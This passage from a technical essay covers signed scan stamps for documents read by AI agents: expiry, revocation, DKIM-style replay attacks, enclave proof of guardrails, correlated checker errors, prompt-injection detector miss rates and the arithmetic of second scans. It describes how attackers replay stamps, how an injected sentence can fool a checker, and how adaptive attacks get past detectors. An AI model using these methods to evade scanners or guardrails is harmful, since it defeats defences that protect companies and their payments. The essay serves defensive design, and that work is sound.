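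A harmful document does damage only when an agent reads it. If agents open 2,000 of the documents at random each day, each document has a 2 per cent chance of being opened that day. The table includes two rules triggered by updates instead of dates, and its figures are based on one update in the 30 days.

| Rule | Scans in 30 days | Document-days of exposure | Detectable attacks that agents read |
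|---|---|---|---|
| One-day expiry | 3,000,000 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Thirty-day expiry | 100,000 | 600 | 12 |
| Background rescan, finished in a day | 100,000 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Rescan when an agent first opens a document after the update | At most 60,000 | 0 | 0 |

Rescanning each document when it is opened is clearly the best of the four options here. The harmful documents stay in storage, but no agent accepts one on an old stamp. Each scan does add a delay, which matters more for a chat agent than for one that pays invoices.

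If updates arrive every day, the background rescan requires as many scans as one-day expiry. Rescanning on opening still requires at most 60,000 scans, but a stamp then saves a scan only when services read the same document between two updates. The extraction agent can usually rely on the stamp because it opens the PDF a minute after the gateway's scan, while the payment agent opens it days later and usually has to scan it again.

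Expiry is still useful when a receiver doesn't learn of a scanner update. Thirty days is probably too long for anything that can trigger a payment, but one day causes too much rescanning if the company already enforces a minimum scanner version.

### Withdrawing a stamp

The scanner still passes the invoice that an investigator has found harmful, so each rescan gives it a fresh stamp. An expiry date or a minimum scanner version therefore won't stop the payment agent from accepting it. The company can instead put the invoice on a revocation list, which receivers check before accepting a stamp. The entry should include the document's digest, not just one stamp, or the gateway will stamp the next copy as clean. A single entry can also revoke every stamp from a faulty release of the scanner.

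Recall removes the item itself. In Microsoft's hosted mail service, zero-hour auto purge (ZAP) monitors updates to the spam and malware signatures and searches mail that has already reached users. Microsoft says this is needed because some malware is undetectable when it arrives and because attackers can make content harmful after delivery. ZAP quarantines a message containing malware whether or not the user has read it, but acts on spam only if the message is unread.

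ZAP searches only the last 48 hours of delivered mail. If the 100,000 documents in the example had arrived evenly over 30 days, a recall with the same limit would reach about three of the 40 detectable attacks. ZAP also doesn't cover mailboxes on a company's own servers, and a company's allow lists can override it. ZAP used to skip deleted messages, but Microsoft (2026) announced in May that ZAP would start searching the Deleted Items folder in June.

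One of ZAP's exceptions works like a clean stamp that renews itself. An administrator can report that Microsoft wrongly blocked something, and the resulting allow entry lasts by default for 45 days after its last use. An entry for a supplier that emails every week may therefore never expire, even if an intruder later takes over the supplier's mailbox.

In an agent pipeline, a recall has to find the original file and anything derived from it. By the time the investigator identifies the invoice, a summary of it is also in the shared memory. A lineage record can lead from the PDF to that summary, so the company can delete both, but deleting them doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone out.

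Apart from expiry, these measures work only if news reaches the right machine, and an attacker may try to block it.

| Measure | What it stops | When the status service is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Any stamp past its date | Nothing changes, because the receiver needs only its own clock |
| Minimum accepted version | Stamps from outdated checkers or rules | The receiver uses the last minimum it received, which may be too low |
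| Revocation list | Items and checkers that somebody has reported | The receiver can't see entries added since its last copy |
| Recall | Copies that the service can find | Harmful copies stay in place, and the receiver gets no warning |

A receiver can limit the damage by setting a maximum age for its copy of the list. Suppose the company publishes a signed list every hour and the payment agent accepts copies up to four hours old. A brief outage then causes no delay, and an attacker who blocks the service can keep the agent relying on an old list for at most four hours. Once its copy is too old, the agent treats every stamp as "not checked". The same limit can apply to the minimum version.

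*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, a draft by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (November 2026), proposes a successor to the DKIM email signature. Under the draft, a signature doesn't pass if the server can't get a valid public key, but the type of error depends on the cause. If the request for the key times out, the server reports a temporary error, since a later attempt may succeed. If the key doesn't exist or its owner has revoked it, the error is permanent.

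*AgentTrust* (2026) is a system that evaluates agents' tool calls before they run and sends ambiguous ones to a language model. If that model is unreachable or returns an unreadable answer, the system returns "review" rather than "allow".

### Replay: a valid stamp with new readers

A fresh stamp can also mislead if an attacker shows it to receivers the checker did not intend. Email has this problem with DKIM signatures. Anyone who obtains a signed message can pass it on with its signature intact, so the same attack carries over to stamps. *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (Chuang, Crocker and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

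1. A spammer gets an account with a mail provider that signs its users' mail and has a good reputation.
2. The spammer sends one message from that account to another mailbox they control. The provider doesn't recognise it as spam, and signs it.
3. The spammer takes the delivered copy, with its signature, and sends it to thousands or millions of other people.
4. The receiving servers verify the signature and, because of the provider's reputation, are more likely to put the message in people's inboxes.

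DKIM signs the content of a message but not its envelope, the delivery addresses that mail servers use. The spammer can therefore change the addresses without breaking the signature, and each copy looks like legitimately forwarded mail. Chuang and colleagues call replay commonplace, though DKIM's designers considered it only hypothetical. Replay also harms the provider's honest users, because once receivers notice the spam, they lower the provider's reputation, and ordinary mail from it starts landing in spam folders.

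A similar attack could work on a scanning vendor that stamps documents for 50 companies with one key. An attacker signs up as a customer and submits poisoned invoices until one passes. If the scanner misses 5 per cent of them and each attempt is independent, this takes 20 tries on average. The attacker then sends that invoice and its stamp to the other customers. Those that accept outside stamps skip their own scan, even if their stricter rules would have caught the attack.

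Naming the receiver in the stamp prevents this. DKIM2 signs the delivery addresses, and the receiving server compares them with the addresses used in the actual delivery. A forwarder that sends the message to a new address has to add its own signature, which proves it handled the message. Receiver names in check stamps must be unique across companies, because "payment agent" alone would match an agent at every one of the vendor's customers.

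Naming the receiver in the stamp doesn't prevent replay to the same receiver, because the payment agent's name is correct on the second copy too. A one-time number prevents this as long as the agent stores the numbers it has seen. Expiry keeps that record short, since the agent rejects older stamps and can delete their numbers. With 400 invoices a day and seven-day stamps, it has to store about 2,800 numbers. DKIM2 sets a 14-day limit on signatures partly so that servers can safely discard the records they use to detect replay.

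Because several receivers share a stamp, each has to keep its own record of used numbers. The same number can therefore be used once at each receiver instead of once overall.

Chuang and colleagues raise a similar question about whether one signature should name everyone a message is addressed to or each person should get a separate copy. DKIM2 allows both. Separate copies would also work for stamps. The gateway would scan the invoice once and sign one stamp for each receiver, each with a single name and number. The extra signatures take very little computing, but the gateway has to know the receivers in advance. An agent the company adds next month would need a new stamp, issued from the gateway's stored verdict.

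DKIM2 has no one-time number for this purpose. Signers can use its optional "nonce" field for anything. Large mail providers can instead count copies of the same original that arrive through a forwarder, and treat them as suspicious if the forwarder hasn't marked the message as going to several people. Counting is a sensible way to detect spam sent in thousands of copies, but it is too slow for payments, where even the second copy can cost money.

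### Cached verdicts in AI tools

Issuing new stamps from stored verdicts requires a cache, and several AI tools already have one. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes a way to reuse human approvals of agents' actions. It requires the key used to look up an old decision to include everything that affected that decision, or a separate check to cover what the key omits. It also requires current proof that the relevant credential is valid. Each reuse creates a new record, and if no earlier decision matches, the request goes to a person.

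In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) examined 12 open-source programs that use language models to look for flaws in code, and found two that don't meet that condition. The first, raptor, stores the model's verdicts under a key made from the model's name, its instructions and the prompt. The key leaves out raptor's version, and by default the entries never expire. Evron, who helps maintain raptor, ran the code that makes the key and found that the key stayed the same after an update that didn't alter the prompt. Scanned code that hadn't changed would therefore keep its old clean verdict after such an update.

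Capital One's VulnHunter has an option to resume a batch of scans. It skips any repository (a project's collection of code) that already has a results file of more than 100 bytes, even if the code has changed since. When Evron used this option on a repository with earlier results, VulnHunter scanned nothing.

A third tool, Vercel's deepsec, gives old records priority over new findings. If somebody marks a flaw as fixed and it later returns, deepsec merges the new finding into the old record and keeps the status "fixed". A receiver that holds a clean stamp and a later harmful verdict for the same digest should instead give the later verdict priority. Evron's examples show that these faults exist, but not how often they hide a real flaw.

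*AgentTrust* stores its model's verdict on a tool call under a SHA-256 digest of the call and its context, with a time limit. If less than 20 per cent of the context has changed, and only at the end, it sends the model just the new text and a summary of the earlier verdict. This saves computing, but the model could miss an attack split between the old text and the new, as in the two Harlow Paper emails. The published algorithm also leaves the model's version out of the digest, so an old verdict could still be used after an upgrade, until it expires.

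A follow-up paper, also titled *AgentTrust* (2026), found that reusing verdicts fails when a harmless action and a malicious one look the same, because the cache returns one action's verdict for the other. The revised system shows earlier decisions to the model as background and asks for a new verdict each time. It stores a decision only if two models agree on it.

The closest work on retrieved documents concerns cached answers, not scan verdicts. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a simple wording comparison to decide whether a stored answer is still supported, which rejects most dangerous reuse with little overhead. *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) describes another method that also checks source versions. A cached scan verdict needs the scanner's version as well, because the scanner can improve while the document stays the same.

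ClawHub is a registry of skills (packages of instructions and code) for the AI agent OpenClaw. OpenClaw automatically approves a skill if VirusTotal's AI analysis finds it benign, but rescans all active skills every day in case a clean one becomes malicious. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, counted 67,453 skills on 31 May 2026. Rescanning that many every day would take about two million scans a month.

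Koc and colleagues' dataset includes a "stale" status for scan results. To measure how often scanners raised an alarm, they grouped stale, failed and missing scans with clean ones, since none of them is an alarm. This grouping is reasonable for counting alarms, but a receiver that used it would accept a skill whose scan was out of date.

Daily rescans also can't find what the scanners don't recognise. In The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers warn that a cleverly hidden prompt injection may get through. *After the Party* (2026), a later study of the registry, compared three scanners with a separate reference judgment. An estimated 24 per cent of the skills that none of the three flagged deserved a flag.

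## What a valid stamp proves, and when to scan again

Those unflagged skills could all have carried fresh, valid stamps. A stamp that passes every test proves that somebody with the checker's key signed a statement about this exact text. The receiver still has to trust that the checker ran the program named in the stamp and that the program's verdict is right. Special hardware can largely confirm that the program ran. How far to trust the verdict depends on error rates, which also determine whether another scan is worthwhile.

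### Proof that the checker ran

A company that runs its own gateway knows which scanner it installed, but an outside vendor could save money by skipping the scan and signing "clean" anyway. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for AI agents offered as online services. A developer may advertise a guardrail (a checker that screens the agent's inputs and outputs), but users can't see whether it runs.

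The system puts the agent and the guardrail in an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.

1. The developer puts the guardrail, its settings and the code that connects it to the agent into one public program.
2. The enclave loads this program and computes its digest, called the measurement.
3. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, so its instructions stay secret. Software in the enclave passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through the guardrail.
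4. When the agent responds, the program hashes the input and the response together. The enclave signs a record containing that digest and the measurement, with a key that belongs to the hardware platform and not to the developer.
5. The user computes the measurement from the public code and the digest from the text, compares both with the record, and verifies the signature.

For a check stamp, the input would be the invoice and the response the verdict. The measurement identifies the checker's actual code, so attackers couldn't repeat what they did with Trivy, where they swapped the program behind a familiar version label.

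Jin and colleagues simulated tampering on Amazon's version of this hardware by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed record 100 times and the agent's response 100 times. Every change caused verification to fail. Digests and signatures are designed to detect these changes, so the test confirms that the system works as intended but not that it would withstand other attacks.

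Several gaps remain. The agent runs in the same enclave as the guardrail, so a bug in the public program could let the agent bypass the guardrail. A dishonest developer can study the public guardrail and find wording that gets past it. In the experiments, the guardrail's language model ran on an outside service, so the measurement covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. The chat version leaves the user's question out of the digest, so somebody could present a genuine record of one answer as the reply to a different question.

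Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. They tested Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on conversations from a toxicity dataset. It caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content. The other 46 per cent would have passed with a valid proof.

### What five services save

Llama Guard 3 took an average of 421.2 milliseconds per check on an ordinary server and 546.7 in the enclave. Producing the signed record took another 97.8 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5.1. If five services each run an ordinary scan of the same text, the total is

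$$5 \times 421.2 = 2{,}106 \text{ ms}.$$

With one enclave scan, one signed record and four verifications, it is

$$546.7 + 97.8 + 4 \times 5.1 \approx 665 \text{ ms},$$

or 68 per cent less. The enclave already saves time with two services, at 650 milliseconds instead of 842. In the invoice pipeline, only the extraction agent reads the same text as the gateway, so the saving would be about 190 milliseconds per invoice.

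Most of that saving comes from skipping scans, which an ordinary signature also allows. For five services, a scan outside the enclave with an ordinary signed stamp would take roughly 425 milliseconds in total, so the enclave adds about 240 milliseconds. Its server also costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $1,680 instead of $91 over a year of continuous use. The expense makes sense for a vendor whose customers have no other way to confirm that it scans their documents, but a company relying on its own gateway gains much less.

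Stamps also save little time when the checker is very fast. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), a study of which detectors to run on each request, includes detectors that take about 6 to 450 milliseconds. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), a simple classifier averaged 0.32 milliseconds per text. Verifying an enclave record would take about 16 times as long as running that classifier again.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

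Suppose all five services run Llama Guard 3 on the same text. They will almost always reach the same verdict, so the miss rate stays at 46 per cent. If they instead run five different checkers, each with a 46 per cent miss rate and independent errors, the chance that all five miss an unsafe text is

$$0.46^5 \approx 0.02,$$

or about 2 per cent. These figures come from a toxicity test, so they illustrate the arithmetic and don't estimate how often a scanner would miss an injected invoice.

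False alarms accumulate in the same way. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the safe content. Five independent checkers with that rate would flag 44 per cent of safe texts at least once.

Microsoft's advice for Forefront fits this arithmetic. Microsoft told administrators to turn the stamp off only if the later server used different engines or filter settings. It also recommended using the same engines and settings on all Edge and Hub servers, so that a stamp from any of them meant the same thing.

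A different engine helps only if it catches what the first one misses. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this for checkers that approve or block agents' actions. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One checker was a list of 174 text patterns, and four others were language models.

| Pair of checkers | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if errors are independent | Both missed |
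|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern list and language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The chance that a second checker catches a harmful item the first one missed is

$$q = 1 - \frac{\text{share that both miss}}{\text{share that the first misses}}.$$

The second language model caught 89.5 per cent of the harmful actions on its own, but only about half of those the first model missed. The pattern list was less accurate on its own, but it caught about 88 per cent of the first model's misses. A company choosing a second scanner should therefore compare how well candidates catch the attacks its first scanner misses.

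Buying the second model from another company may not help much. In Yang's study, a DeepSeek model shared about as many errors with other companies' models as models from the same company shared with each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) offers likely reasons, including that companies train on overlapping public text and test on the same benchmarks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so upgrading both scanners could make their errors more alike.

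Adding more models has similar limits. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), every model tested got the same 3 per cent of hard questions wrong. A calculation from the average correlation between pairs of models gave 0.5 per cent, although according to the paper this method overstates the gap.

Yang's pattern list missed 52.9 per cent of harmful actions in a test set about cloud systems and related areas that its rules didn't cover. None of the test actions came from an attacker who was adapting to the checkers. Patterns may also work less well on documents than on commands. A list of 75 patterns in *The Mirror Design Pattern* caught only 14 per cent of malicious texts.

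In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) took about 210 malicious texts and added to each a sentence claiming that the content was verified safe and instructing the checker to answer "No". The miss rate of a general-purpose language model rose from 71 to 81 per cent, while the miss rates of two small classifiers trained to detect injections fell from 56 to 4 per cent and from 68 to 19 per cent. A forged stamp in an invoice could likewise fool one scanner and alert another.

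### Current miss rates

A scanner's miss rate varies so much with the type of attack and document that a company can't simply look it up. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen injection detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, supplied the kinds of records that agents' tools return. BIPIA supplied emails, tables and code. Liu set each detector to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless items. The table shows the resulting miss rates for five of the detectors.

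| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 18% | 0% | 62% |
| Wolf Defender | 26% | 9% | 97% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 31% | 42% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 98% | 47% | 5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 99.5% | 90% | 99% |

PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its training data included more than 1,100 BIPIA examples. The data also included most of the attack sentences used in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. When those sentences appeared inside tool records, PIGuard caught them no more often than sentences it hadn't been trained on. So the best way to choose a scanner for invoices is to test candidates on invoices, including some with planted attacks.

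You can't tell which clean verdicts are doubtful from the detector's score. In Biswas's main test of three detectors, miss rates ranged from 1 to 97 per cent depending on the attack. But when a detector missed an attack, on average it rated the text at least 99 per cent likely to be safe. A slightly stricter threshold would therefore catch few of the missed attacks.

Even these results are optimistic, because they used fixed attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that blocked 94.5 per cent of web pages containing the original injections. They then let an automated attacker revise its text up to 64 times, using feedback from the agent's earlier responses. The detector slowed this attacker more than it stopped it. After eight attempts, attacks had succeeded on 60 per cent of 1,024 tasks with the detector and 79 per cent without it. By the end, the figures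 were 84 and 94 per cent.

A much smaller test in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) found the same problem. One detector caught 19 of 20 attacks before the attacker adapted and none afterwards.

Retraining can restore detection but increase false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) retrained a detector on pop-up attacks that had compromised two types of web agent in 91.5 and 87 per cent of tests. The retrained detector cut both rates to zero, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 per cent to 38.9 per cent for one agent and 76.7 per cent for the other.

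### When a second scan pays

A second scan prevents a loss only if the text is harmful, the first scan missed it, and the second one catches it. Let $p$ be the chance that a text is harmful before any scan, $m$ the first checker's miss rate, $q$ the chance that the second scan catches a miss, $L$ the loss if the attack succeeds, and $c$ the cost of the second scan. The receiver should scan again when

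$$p \times m \times q \times L > c.$$

Strictly, the left side should be divided by the share of all texts that pass the first scan, because the receiver is deciding only about texts that have passed. The division makes almost no difference if attacks are rare and the scanner raises few false alarms.

The cost of a scan includes dealing with false alarms, which can cost much more than the computing. Suppose a scan costs 0.1p to run, 1 per cent of harmless texts trigger an alarm, and each alarm takes £2 of a clerk's time. The full cost is then 2.1p per text. Chen and colleagues' small detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the frontier models they compared it with cost between $19 and $181. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of those frontier models, flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of harmless pages, which would add roughly 28p per text at £2 per alarm.

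The table applies the rule with hypothetical figures. One invoice in 1,000 is poisoned, the gateway misses 20 per cent of those, and a different language model catches half the misses, as in Yang's study. Each scan costs 2.1p.

| Second scan | Chance of catching a miss | Possible loss | Expected saving | Scan again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser, different scanner | 50% | £50 | 0.5p | No |
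| Payment agent, same scanner on the original PDF | 1% | £4,800 | 1p | No |
| Payment agent, different scanner | 50% | £4,800 | 48p | Yes |
| Payment agent, different scanner, after the supplier register has stopped 95% of attacks | 50% | £4,800 | 2.4p | Only just |

For the summariser, the £50 is the cost of finding and correcting a bad entry in the shared memory. That figure applies only if the payment agent makes its own checks before money moves. If it doesn't, a bad summary could lead directly to a wrong payment, and the company should use £4,800 for the summariser as well. With these assumptions, a second scan is worthwhile when the possible loss is more than £210.

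The comparison with the supplier register should come first because it costs very little. After that comparison, a second scan can still catch attacks that leave the account number unchanged, such as one that inflates the amount, but its expected saving is only slightly more than its cost.

The first miss rate applies only to text the first checker inspected. For an attack like the two Harlow Paper emails, $m$ is 1, because no earlier scan covered the combined text. The payment agent therefore has more reason to scan a new summary than an unchanged PDF with a valid stamp.

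An attacker who adapts to the gateway's scanner raises $m$, which makes a second scan more valuable. But if the attacker can also test against the second scanner, $q$ falls, possibly to almost zero, and restricting what the agent can do is a better use of money than adding another scanner of the same kind.

The payment agent's own model reads the text, but that doesn't count as a second scan. Chen and colleagues asked models to look for injections on web pages and, separately, to carry out tasks using the same pages. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it had flagged that page in the detection test. So the company needs to ask for a verdict in a separate conversation, before the agent starts work.

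The same scanner can also catch more attacks if it reads a document in a different form. Chen and colleagues gave each model three text versions of every page, each containing the full injection. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7 per cent of attacks on the text version where it did best, and 87.7 per cent when an alarm on any of the three versions counted as a detection. This improves detection without a second model, but it takes three scans and gives the scanner three chances to raise a false alarm.

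### Why "clean" depends on the receiver

A clean verdict applies only to the threats the checker looked for. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), a detector built for prompt injection caught only 38.3 per cent of messages designed to make an AI system reveal its hidden instructions. Such a message does little damage if the summariser's instructions contain nothing secret, but it could do real harm if the receiver is a purchasing agent whose instructions include the highest price the company will pay.

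What the receiving agent can do also matters. Chen and colleagues distinguished attacks that only had to change an agent's answer from those that had to make it change something else, such as a file or an account. Their adapted attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 41 per cent of the time for the first kind and 8 per cent for the second. An agent that can only answer questions is exposed only to the first kind, while a payment agent is exposed to both, and a successful attack of the second kind can do far more harm.

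Suppose the gateway stamps an invoice as clean and raises false alarms on a share $f$ of harmless invoices. The chance that the stamped invoice is harmful is

$$r = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With the figures above and $f$ at 1 per cent, $r$ is about 1 in 5,000. If the invoice goes into a search index, where a bad result might waste £1 of somebody's time, the expected loss is about 0.02p. If the payment agent uses it to send £4,800, the expected loss is about 97p. The chance of harm is the same in both cases, but the expected loss is 4,800 times as large in the second.

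A company can reduce that risk without improving the scanner. If the payment agent can send at most £500 without a person's approval, the expected loss falls to about 10p.

The meaning of some verdicts also depends on whether the receiver has someone to review the text. One language model in Yang's study answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 1.4 per cent of the harmful actions if a person reviewed those 47 and stopped them, but 9.8 per cent if nobody did. A stamp should record "needs review" as a separate verdict, and a receiver with no reviewer available should treat it as a refusal.

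### How many passed items to check again

The company needs a miss rate to apply the rule for a second scan, but it can't measure that rate from the gateway's stamps. It can look for misses by choosing passed invoices at random and rescanning them with a different scanner or having a person read them.

If a share $r$ of passed invoices is harmful and the second check catches each one with probability $q$, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random checks is

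$$1 - (1 - rq)^n.$$

For a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the company needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - rq)}.$$

If 1 per cent of passed invoices are harmful and the second check catches every harmful one it sees, checking 299 passed invoices at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the harmful share is below 1 per cent, but it wouldn't show that the share is zero.

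| Harmful share of passed invoices | Second check catches | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 | 100% | 14,978 |

A pipeline that handles 400 invoices a day could do 299 checks in less than a day. At the more realistic rate of 1 in 5,000, it would have to check every invoice for more than five weeks. Spot checks are therefore better at detecting a broken scanner or a large wave of attacks getting through than at finding rare misses.

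The company can measure the gateway's miss rate by planting known attacks in test invoices and counting how many the gateway passes. If it plants 300 and the gateway passes 60, the estimated miss rate is 20 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The test invoices must be unable to trigger real payments. They should also include new kinds of attack, because a scanner that catches all the old ones may still miss most of the new ones.

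The company should choose invoices for spot checks only after the gateway has stamped them, and in a way that outsiders can't predict. If it always checked the first invoice of the day, an attacker could avoid the check by sending theirs later. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, 299 checks will flag about three harmless invoices, so a person has to examine each alarm before the company counts it as a miss.
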